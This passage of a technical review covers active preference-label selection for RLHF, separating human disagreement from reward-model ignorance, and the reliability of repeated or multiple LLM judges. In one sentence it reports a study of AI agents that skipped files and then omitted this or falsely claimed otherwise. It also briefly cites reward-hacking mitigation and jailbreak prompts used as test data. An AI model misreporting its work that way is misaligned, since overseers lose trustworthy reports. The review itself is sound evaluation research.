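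Xie and colleagues also prove that passive exploration can fail badly. Their example has only two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never writes the better one. Ordinary online DPO, which labels pairs sampled from the current policy, may not sample that response for a very long time. With constant probability, its policy remains at least 1/8 below the best achievable penalized reward for the first ½e^(1/(8β)) labels, which is about 260 labels for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01.

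For XPO, the number of labels needed to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly as

C · log|Π| / ε²

where |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce. The constant C, called coverability, measures how well one fixed distribution of responses can cover all of those policies. It is at most 2 when there are two possible responses, so XPO avoids the exponential wait in the example. For long texts, C could be enormous unless the possible policies have a lot in common.

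The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the best policy, and that no policy's probabilities differ too much from the reference policy's. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which is hard because the added term makes the loss non-convex. The full bound on ε includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of possible rewards. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. Developers can therefore use the theorem to see how the need for labels grows, but not to calculate how many to buy.

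The practical evidence for XPO is weak. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a preference model as the rater. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for DPO without the added term. Xie and colleagues warn that results can differ by 3 or 4 points between random seeds. When Liu and colleagues tested XPO with continual updates, it slightly beat passive training at 1 billion parameters but did worse at the larger sizes. It also beat passive training at 1 billion parameters when GPT-4o-mini was the rater.

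### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

In 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the largest savings. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the reward model used the same kind of network as its backbone. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback. As in the 2024 study, it sampled its choices from Bradley–Terry probabilities. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects.

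The reward model has one main head, which gives the ordinary score, and 100 pairs of small networks for estimating uncertainty. Each pair has a fixed prior network with two layers of 256 units and a trainable network with two layers of 1,024 units. The epistemic index selects a pair, and the model adds the outputs of that pair's two networks. The backbone and main head train together on the labels, and the trainable networks then learn from the same labels without changing the backbone. The added parts increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

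Training repeats the following steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which can form 120 pairs.
2. The infomax rule picks the pair whose preference probability varies most across the 100 networks.
3. The simulated rater chooses between the two responses.
4. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
5. The policy learns from the main head's preference probabilities, both on these prompts and on 64 further prompts without labels.

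Step 5 makes the policy more likely to write responses that the reward model predicts will win and less likely to write those it predicts will lose. The training signal is the predicted probability of winning minus ½, plus a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Without the nudge, the policy's performance collapsed after a number of batches unless they lowered the learning rate, which also reduced performance. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights.

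On 1,000 new prompts, they measured the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer the trained policy's response to the original policy's. They compared their method with offline training, which collects all the labels on the original policy's responses, then trains the reward model, then the policy. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched what offline training achieved with 200,000.

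They also projected a thousandfold saving, in which a million labels would do the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rates of both methods with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each method. On these curves, the saving grows as a power of n, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two values of b, minus 1. A saving of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million requires a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230.

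The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels used in the experiment. It assumes that both win rates approach 100%, but a 9-billion-parameter policy may level off before reaching that, as the learning curves did in 2024.

### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty?

The tenfold saving combines the effects of uncertainty and of online updating, in which the policy and reward model learn from each batch before the next one. Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

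| Method | Responses come from | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original policy | Random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current policy | Random, from 16 candidates |
| Information-directed | The current policy | The most disputed of 16 candidates |

The difference between the last two rows best measures the value of using uncertainty to choose comparisons. The information-directed method also has a larger main head, but a larger head didn't help the other methods. The difference between offline and online training reflects more than fresher responses, because the online method also uses the affirmative nudge and gives the policy extra training pairs chosen by reward.

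Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring enormous gains, but they show the split only as curves, without separate numbers. A newsletter article, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, gives the same interpretation, noting that periodic and online training help but do not close the gap. The comparison with periodic training is little help in interpreting the 20,000-label result, because that method had not yet retrained its policy.

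It is also unclear whether the gain requires a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Disagreement was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral.", so the selection rule avoided wasting a label on two answers with the same meaning. But these pairs came from the initial reward model, before it had trained on any labels, so the disagreement came from the random starting weights. At that stage, a simple measure of how different two responses are might have picked similar pairs, though the experiment did not test this.

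*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tests more directly whether disagreement helps, by using it to decide which prompts the rater should label. Each ensemble member votes for the best of 20 candidates, and the method calculates the entropy of the votes, −Σ p log p, where p is a candidate's share of the votes. The entropy is 0 if all members agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two candidates. The rater labels the prompts with high entropy, and the ensemble's average prediction supplies the label for the others.

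In the control experiment, the same proportion of prompts went to the rater but were chosen at random. Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of labels. This is good evidence that disagreement itself helped, at least with a small policy and a reward model as the rater.

They also compared their method with passive online DPO and with Liu and colleagues' method on AlpacaEval 2, where a separate language model judges the responses and the score corrects for length. The number of labels is in parentheses:

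| Policy | Before training | Passive | Liu and colleagues | Singhal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama, 1 billion | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

The two uncertainty-based methods score similarly except on Qwen, and the 8-billion-parameter results come from single runs. Singhal and colleagues used 30–40% fewer labels, which is a clearer difference than the scores.

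Errors that all ensemble members share are a problem here too, because infomax selects comparisons on which the members disagree. With Singhal and colleagues' method, the ensemble would label the affected prompts itself and train the policy toward the error. Labelers would see some of these errors in randomly chosen pairs, so it seems sensible to reserve part of the budget for such pairs.

### Why did an earlier test with human labels find no gain?

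Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing at random. The later experiments differ from theirs in several ways, and no study has tested these differences separately, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

The most important difference may be where the responses came from. Gleave and Irving could pick only one of 16 existing comparisons at each step. The later methods choose among new responses to each prompt, and 16 responses give 120 possible pairs, while 100 give 4,950. When the policy also learns, each round of labels changes which responses come next. There are then more chances to find an informative pair, and the labels concern responses that the policy writes.

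The studies also measured success differently. Gleave and Irving used accuracy on held-out comparisons, while the later studies used the quality of the chosen or generated responses. In the five-candidate example, labeling the pair A and C helps a system return a better answer but might hardly change its accuracy over all ten pairs.

The architecture may also matter. Gleave and Irving suspected that their fine-tuned ensemble members were too similar. The later ensembles instead use small heads and keep them different with a penalty or fixed prior networks. Dwaracherla and colleagues saw little improvement beyond ten such heads.

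Finally, Gleave and Irving used real human labels in their selection experiment. Liu and colleagues' main rater and Singhal and colleagues' rater were perfectly consistent. The Google DeepMind raters were noisy. In the 2024 study, two labels on the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average, which is a realistic rate. But the raters' noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumed. Real people can differ in consistent ways, make systematic mistakes and find some comparisons harder than others. An uncertainty rule may send them an unusually large share of the hard comparisons.

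Simulated labels probably don't explain the whole difference. When Gleave and Irving replaced the labelers with a reward model, their ensembles' disagreement still tracked errors only weakly. But they didn't repeat the selection experiment with the simulated labels.

Singhal and colleagues name real human feedback as a direction for future work. A convincing test would collect new human labels on a policy's responses as it trains, using the same number of labels for random pairs as for pairs on which the ensemble members' scores disagree. Other people would then judge the two resulting policies. The test should also record how long each comparison takes, since a tenfold reduction in labels would be less useful if the chosen comparisons took much longer to judge.

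## Can a reward model tell disagreement among people from its own ignorance?

A reward model that learns from one anonymous label per comparison cannot reliably distinguish disagreement among people from its own ignorance, because both lead to predictions near 50%. Some newer reward models predict a spread of opinion along with the score, but whether that spread reflects real disagreement depends mostly on the data. Several people's labels on the same pair, graded answers, or a record of who gave each label can help.

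### What a prediction near 50% can mean

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates three levels: a single annotator, the pool of annotators, and the model's knowledge of the pool. A prediction of 50% can come from any of them. These are the extreme cases:

| Reason for the 50% | Same person, asked twice, agrees | Two different people agree | Prediction after many more labels |
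|---|---|---|---|
| People have opposite but stable tastes | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Each person chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone agrees, but the model hasn't learned on what | 100% | 100% | Near 0% or 100% |

Only the last row involves an error. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that people who see no difference between two responses still have to pick one if the form doesn't allow ties.

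*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including the labeler's identity, momentary noise, and the criterion the labeler was applying.

### What the confusion costs

Suppose people split evenly on one pair and agree unanimously on another, and the model predicts 50% for both. On the unanimous pair, five matching labels raise the estimated share of people who prefer the chosen response to 86%, if every share seemed equally likely beforehand. On the divided pair, the estimate is still about 50% after a hundred labels. A rule that requests labels for pairs with predictions near 50% would therefore keep selecting the divided pair. Gleave and Irving suspected that this had happened in their experiment. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*,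 Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) conjectured that a label's usefulness depends more on epistemic than on aleatoric uncertainty, and their experiments gave this some support.

The extra labels do help if the developer wants to know how divided people are. Estimating a share with a standard error of 5 points takes 100 labels when the true share is 50%, but 19 when it is 95%. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) accordingly suggests assigning more annotators to divisive items.

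A model can separate the two kinds of uncertainty and still choose poorly which labels to request. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), which tested emotion labeling in text, the aleatoric estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with annotators' disagreement on validation data. But using the same model's epistemic uncertainty to choose which labels to request failed badly, while random choice remained stable.

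Subtracting variance across users also penalizes responses that only some people like. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, helps a minority a great deal and slightly annoys everyone else. If the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%, and leaving it out is worth 0, its average value is 1.2 and the variance across users is 19.4. Subtracting half the variance gives −8.5, so a policy trained on that reward would learn to leave the information out. If the members of an ensemble all predicted the average correctly, they would not disagree, so there would be no penalty.

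### Why one label per pair is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one fixed reward and puts all the randomness in the choice. To see what this hides, suppose that a labeler chooses y over y′ when

Δ + e + h > 0

where Δ is the average reward gap, e is momentary noise with variance 1, and h is the labeler's own lasting deviation from the average, with variance v. If both are normally distributed, this is a probit model, and the share of people who choose y is

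P = Φ(Δ/√(1 + v))

A gap of 1 with no added variance gives Φ(1), or 84%. A gap of 2 with an added variance of 3 gives Φ(2/2), which is also 84%. One label per person, from however many anonymous people, cannot distinguish the two cases. Other questions can:

| | Gap 1, added variance 0 | Gap 2, added variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses y | 84% | 84% |
| Two different people agree | 73% | 73% |
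| The same person, asked twice, agrees | 73% | 86% |
| A person calls y significantly better | 31% | 60% |
| A person calls the pair a tie | 24% | 12% |

For the last two rows, a person reports a significant preference when the gap they perceive is at least 1.5, and a tie when it is below 0.5 in either direction. Graded answers therefore help only if people use roughly the same cut-offs.

Comparing more responses to the same prompt also helps, given enough assumptions. Suppose each response has its own normal distribution of rewards, independent of the others. Three responses then give three choice probabilities but leave four unknowns: two gaps between mean rewards and, because the overall scale is arbitrary, two free variances. Four responses give six probabilities and six unknowns, so a solution becomes possible in principle. The problem is harder without such assumptions. The survey *From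 RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of preferences in a mixed population, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover even the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons, however much data it has, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. In the Pell Grant example, if the information were worth 1 to low-income students instead of 10, its average value would be −0.6 instead of 1.2, but every user would still make the same choice, so the comparisons would be the same.

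According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, Bradley–Terry training instead ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. With only these two answers, the one with the grant information loses 80% of the time, so its score is lower by log 4, or about 1.4.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of rewards over the hidden context. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the loss for a comparison is

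loss = −log Φ((μ⁺ − μ⁻)/√(s⁺² + s⁻²))

where the plus and minus signs mark the chosen and rejected responses. Another version outputs a probability for each of several fixed reward values. Doubling every μ and s leaves the loss unchanged, so the size of s means nothing by itself. They therefore measure r², the share of the total variance in reward that comes from differences between the responses' means.

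The test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model's input did not include the criterion. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture.

The team then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get harmful answers out of a language model. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The version with fixed reward values did so 32% of the time when answers were scored by the average of its distribution, but only 13% of the time when they were scored by the 1st percentile, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Penalizing divisive responses works well here because a harmful answer should score lower even if it is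 helpful, but the same rule would suppress the Pell Grant information. Whether to penalize disagreement among people is therefore partly a question of values, which better estimates wouldn't settle.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state plainly that their spread does not represent uncertainty from limited data. Sun and colleagues make a broader claim for their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model. It keeps the logistic curve and averages over the two reward distributions:

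loss = −log E[σ(d)], with d drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ⁺ − μ⁻ and variance s⁺² + s⁻²

Raising the standard deviation of d from 0 to 2 lowers the chosen response's predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.65 if that response leads by 1, and raises it from 0.27 to 0.35 if it trails by 1. Training therefore narrows the distributions on pairs the model ranks correctly and widens them on pairs it gets wrong. But a lead of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same 0.73 as a lead of 1 with a standard deviation of 0, so a larger lead can offset a larger spread, as in the probit example.

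To test for aleatoric uncertainty, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing fraction of the training labels. Their overlap measure of uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, while an ensemble's spread showed no such pattern. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the overlap measure also rises whenever scores are close together, and an ordinary reward model trained on half-reversed labels would learn nearly equal scores. Also, an ensemble's spread isn't meant to measure label noise.

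The reinforcement learning results are more useful. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with the overlap as a penalty reached a 54.7% win rate against GPT-4o, compared with 49.1% using an ordinary reward model and 50.3% using the best of three ensemble rules. Subtracting the predicted standard deviation instead did not work as well.

Ratings of single responses contain more information than choices. For a rating R, Lou and colleagues' Uncertainty-aware Reward Model can minimize the usual loss for a normal distribution,

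loss = log s + (R − μ)²/(2s²)

which is lowest when μ and s match the mean and standard deviation of the ratings. They also tried an alternative that draws a random reward μ + αs, with α from a standard normal distribution, and minimizes its squared distance from R. Averaged over α, that loss is (μ − R)² + s², so it pushes the spread toward zero.

The alternative loss nevertheless gave the best reward model. When Lou and colleagues started from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, the model trained with the alternative loss scored 89.9 on RewardBench, compared with 88.3 for an ordinary fixed score and 87.6 for the normal-distribution loss. With a stronger starting model, the scores were 92.9, 92.0 and 91.7 in the same order, and the 92.9 beat a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The normal-distribution version, the one trained to estimate the spread, came last both times,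 so the gain in accuracy is not evidence that modeling disagreement helps.

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, avoids assuming a normal distribution. The model predicts 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, from the features of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the quantile at level τ, with prediction q, the loss is

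τ(R − q) if R ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − R) otherwise

At τ = 0.1, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as much per point as one that is too low, so it is lowest when 10% of ratings fall below the prediction q. A small network then sets the weight of each attribute based on the prompt. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for a similar model with single scores.

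Adding up quantiles this way assumes that raters who score a response high on one attribute also score it high on the others. If half of the raters gave a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the other half did the reverse, each rater's average would be 0.5. But the combined quantiles would show half the raters at 0 and half at 1.

Dorka also trained a policy on the average of −e^(−λr) over the predicted distribution, which gives extra weight to low rewards. This ranks responses exactly as Hahami and colleagues' cautious formula does with β = 1/λ, except that the distribution now describes people's opinions instead of the model's uncertainty. The resulting policy had higher predicted rewards in the lowest quarter of the distribution and about the same average. But Dorka used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the result doesn't show that real people would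 have disliked fewer responses.

### Several people's labels on the same pair

The spread a reward model learns from one label or rating per response includes all the variation its features don't explain. Suppose its backbone cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of response pair, and everyone prefers the first response in one kind and the second in the other. With one label per pair, half the labels go each way, just as they would if people were evenly divided, so the model will output the uncertainty caused by its backbone's limitation as human disagreement.

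Two labels per pair reveal the difference. In this example they always match, whereas labels from an evenly divided public match half the time. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. The model predicts two independent answers to the same input and can see the first when predicting the second. If seeing the first answer changes its prediction of the second, the model was missing information that the first answer supplied. If people are split and the model already predicts that split, the first answer doesn't help. The paper proves that a model which uses the first answer whenever that improves its prediction also correctly estimates its epistemic uncertainty. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained with one answer per input can estimate only the total uncertainty.

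For preference data, the two labels have to come from different people. If the same person gives both labels, a stable personal taste makes them match and looks like something the model should have known. *Experts Don't Cheat* did not test the method on reward models, but applying it to them would require only a second label on some of the pairs.

Some datasets do have several labels per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators for each of 12,000. On 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one expressed more than a slight preference. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly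 better.

The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Differences in the amount of detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but asking the same people again would test it more directly.

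They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and measured how well each one identified pairs with strongly diverging preferences. For models with single scores, a smaller lead counted as a prediction of disagreement. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance:

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
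| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded choices | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than chance at identifying divisive pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label. Their leads were, if anything, larger on those pairs. The model trained only on choices uses Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss and was much less accurate than the rest. Zhang and colleagues improved on it by using the grades (tie, slight or significant preference) and by allowing for correlation between the two responses' rewards. They made both changes at once, so the effect of each is unclear, but a gain from the grades would fit the probit example. The best AUROC, 0.648, is still modest.

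The public HelpSteer2 dataset contained only ratings combined across annotators until Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations. Lou and colleagues trained their model on HelpSteer2 at about the time of that release, so it was probably never trained on the disagreement it was meant to represent.

Later work also supports training on labels from several people. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a study of text classification, compared aleatoric estimates with annotators' actual disagreement. The correlation was 0.785 when the model had trained on disagreement labels and 0.523 when it inferred the noise without them. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict several clusters of ratings, and it did so more often for HelpSteer2 responses that had polarized annotators. It remains hard to predict from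 the text alone when raters will split into opposed camps, though. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* found that models often underestimate how polarizing such items are.

### Knowing who gave the label

If a dataset records who gave each label, a model can detect when an annotator departs from the majority in the same way on many pairs, a pattern that momentary noise would not produce. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, describes models that give each annotator a separate head or a learned vector on top of a shared network. These models can estimate how a population would answer by averaging over its members.

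Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use personal characteristics instead of individual identities. All people share one reward function, but they follow it with different reliability:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(g(a) · [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

Here a describes the annotator (such as age, education and experience with language models) and g is a reliability score. Doubling g and halving r would leave the formula unchanged, so Liu and colleagues fix one part of g in advance and learn the rest.

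Having to estimate g makes the reward less certain. In the simplest case, with one unknown weight in r and one in g, the information about the reward weight falls from I₁₁ to

I₁₁ − I₁₂²/I₂₂

where I₁₁ and I₂₂ measure what the data reveal about each weight separately, and I₁₂ how far their effects overlap. If the three values are 100, 50 and 50, the information drops to 50 and the standard error of the reward weight rises from 0.10 to 0.14. An analysis that treated all annotators as equally reliable would report the smaller figure.

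The team applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Estimated reliability was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had ever used a language model directly. The very narrow intervals around these estimates are probably too narrow, because the theory treats the comparisons as independent even though each person supplied about 28 on average. A low score also doesn't have to mean carelessness, since someone with consistent but unusual tastes also gets a low score in this model.

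Liu and colleagues also tried selecting responses by the lower end of the reward's confidence interval. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored these selections higher than the usual ones in 17 of 20 comparisons. The plain version of the rule scored 299.8 with 40 candidates and 249.7 with 128, compared with 294.7 and 244.3 for the usual selection. Both methods lost about 50 points between 40 and 128 candidates, so using the lower end of the interval did little to prevent overoptimization.

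### An ensemble of distributional models

A single distributional model has no separate output for ignorance. On an unfamiliar response, its predicted spread is a guess like any other. An ensemble of such models gives both quantities, through the same split of the variance as in the first section. Suppose three members judge two responses:

| | Divisive response | Unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|
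| Predicted means | 3, 3, 3 | 1.5, 3, 4.5 |
| Predicted variance, each member | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average predicted variance | 2 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the means | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total variance | 2 | 2 |

More labels would help with the unfamiliar response, but for the divisive one someone has to decide whose preferences should count. Lou and colleagues use this kind of ensemble but discard responses with high uncertainty of either sort. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can still fail if all the members share a backbone with a blind spot, because each may predict a large variance there and the ensemble will misclassify its own ignorance as human disagreement.

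*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* avoids part of this problem by estimating epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble and human disagreement from repeated annotations of the same action. The method then reduces an action's value based on both. A developer with both measurements could also weight them separately, to penalize responses with high epistemic uncertainty without suppressing those that only a minority needs.

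## How much uncertainty can be read from repeated or multiple language-model judges?

A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict in writing, often after some reasoning. To estimate how certain a verdict is, a developer can read the judge's probabilities, ask how confident it is, run it several times, or put the same question to several models. The first three use only one model, so they can't reveal its consistent errors. A panel of different models sometimes can, but in recent tests, panels of 9 to 32 judges provided only about as much information as two to four independent ones.

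### Four signals

| Signal | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | The last word | The model, the prompt and the reasoning already written |
| Stated confidence | Nothing has to vary, since the number is one more piece of output | The model and the prompt |
| Vote share over repeated samples | The reasoning and the verdict | The model and the prompt |
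| Votes of a panel | The model | The prompt, and whatever the models have learned in common |

The probability a judge assigns to its verdict token depends on the reasoning that comes before it. Suppose a judge's reasoning favors response A in 70% of samples and response B in the rest, and the judge then gives the matching verdict a probability of 0.999. A single run would show near certainty, even though the judge would choose B in about 30% of repeated runs.

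Stated confidence has no fixed relation to any of these probabilities. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the number may restate the token probabilities, or it may reflect a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

The vote share reflects the variation in reasoning that the token probability does not. It also depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are. At a temperature of zero, every sample should be the same, no matter how doubtful the case is.

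To see what repeated sampling leaves out, let p(w, t) be the probability that model w picks the first response after writing reasoning t, and let p(w) be its average over all the reasoning that w might write. If V is 1 when the first response wins and 0 otherwise, then

Var(V) = E[p(w, t)(1 − p(w, t))] + E[Var(p(w, t) | w)] + Var(p(w))

The terms measure the randomness of the last word, the variation in one model's reasoning, and the variation between models. Only Var(p(w)) corresponds to the epistemic uncertainty that an ensemble estimates. Samples from one model cannot estimate it because w never changes. The vote share may still be a useful clue, since a model that lacks a fact may guess differently each time.

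### Ten samples that agree and are wrong

Suppose a judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one that cites an invented study, and prefers the wrong one in 98% of samples. The probability that ten samples are all wrong is then 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Taking 1,000 samples instead of 10 gives a more precise estimate of the judge's preference rate, cutting the standard error of the vote share from 4.4 percentage points to 0.4, but the share still settles at 98% for the wrong answer.

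A developer doesn't know in advance which cases are like this. Suppose the judge faces three kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Chance that one sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 98% |
| Close | 10% | 50% |
| Misleading | 10% | 2% |

With ten samples per pair, the judge is unanimous on 74% of pairs, and 11% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. With 1,000 samples, the developer could identify the close pairs almost perfectly, but about 11% of the other verdicts would still be wrong. Taking the majority of 1,000 samples would raise accuracy only from 83.6% to 85%.

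### Do confidence and vote share predict errors?

Some judges give more consistent verdicts than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed their verdicts about 14% of the time when judging the same pair again. Their verdicts never changed on many of the 29 tasks, but were close to random on others. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was more consistent. It judged whether AI agents that had skipped some files admitted it, left it out or falsely claimed otherwise, and it gave the same verdict all eight times in 705 of 774 cases.

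Neither result measures accuracy. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) treats agreement across repeated samples as a measure of noise in text generation, and accuracy as something that requires known answers. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well judges check instructions with several constraints, also treats agreement and accuracy separately. Changes in procedure often corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

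Vote share does worst on errors that a model repeats. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a finding that consistency-based detectors perform worse than chance on these errors. This partly follows from the definition, because the test selects errors on which the samples agree and compares them with correct answers on which they sometimes disagree. The practical effect depends on how many of a judge's errors are repeated.

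Earlier studies cited in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. But Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, report that these probabilities exceed 0.999 when a judge writes its verdict in a structured format. For Qwen3.5 judges with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using them to separate right verdicts from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities.

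Qi and colleagues instead score the judge's written reasoning. They check whether its steps support the verdict, how clearly its claims favor one side, and how well it is grounded in evidence. A logistic regression combines the three scores. With this method, the AUROC rose to 0.56–0.70 for the Qwen judges and reached 0.66–0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini. A developer can use the regression to rank doubtful verdicts better without extra calls to the judge, although many errors would still look sound.

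Judges' confidence is also usually too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured confidence in three ways, one of them from token probabilities. The calibration error was 39–47% for GPT-4o and 65–74% for Mistral-Nemo. An overconfident judge with a calibration error of 74% can be right at most 26% of the time, so the Mistral-Nemo figure reflects very poor judging as well as overconfidence.

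*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews earlier work in which stated confidence often clusters at a few round numbers. As with reward models, these numbers can be calibrated on average without showing which verdicts to check. The paper also cites evidence that stated confidence can contain information about answer quality that token probabilities do not.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to expect these problems. Training a model to predict the target labels with a suitable loss encourages calibrated probabilities, but a general-purpose language model hasn't been trained this way for the judging task. One remedy, used in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), is to train a small classifier on the judge's internal activations.

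### The first panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, made the early case for panels. They pooled the verdicts of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and compared the result with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On three question-answering datasets, they measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

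| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member on that dataset | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4. Its members were already better than GPT-4 at this task, so pooling accounted for little of the panel's lead. GPT-4 also improved to 0.725 on Natural Questions when prompted not to overthink. The case for pooling was stronger on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. The panel's correlation with the public ranking was 0.917, compared with 0.883 for its best members.

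### Different companies, same mistakes

A panel needs members that fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this on multiple-choice questions. When two of 71 models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models were more likely to agree on errors when they shared a developer or an architecture, and also when they were more accurate.

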